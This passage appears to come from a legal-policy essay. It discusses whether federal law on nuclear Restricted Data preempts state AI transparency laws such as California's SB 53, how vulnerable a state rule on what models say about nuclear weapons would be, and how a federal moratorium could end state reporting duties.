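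Zhang and Henderson's claim is therefore too broad, but they would be right to say more narrowly that a state could not force a company to publish Restricted Data, because the company would have to break federal law to comply. SB 53 avoids this conflict by allowing redactions. It also does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

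A state law regulating what models say about nuclear weapons would be more vulnerable. If a state punished developers whose models revealed "non-public" weapons information, its lawyers would have to prove in court which information was public and which was secret. They would need help from DOE, which could refuse to comment. A federal judge might well rule that only the federal government can make that distinction.

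Congress could remove the uncertainty by passing a law that expressly overrides state AI rules. Zhang and Henderson note that the 2025 budget bill originally contained a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove. A future ban could end the public reporting duties in California and New York without replacing them. Developers would then decide for themselves how much to publish about nuclear-related AI tests that contain no secrets.
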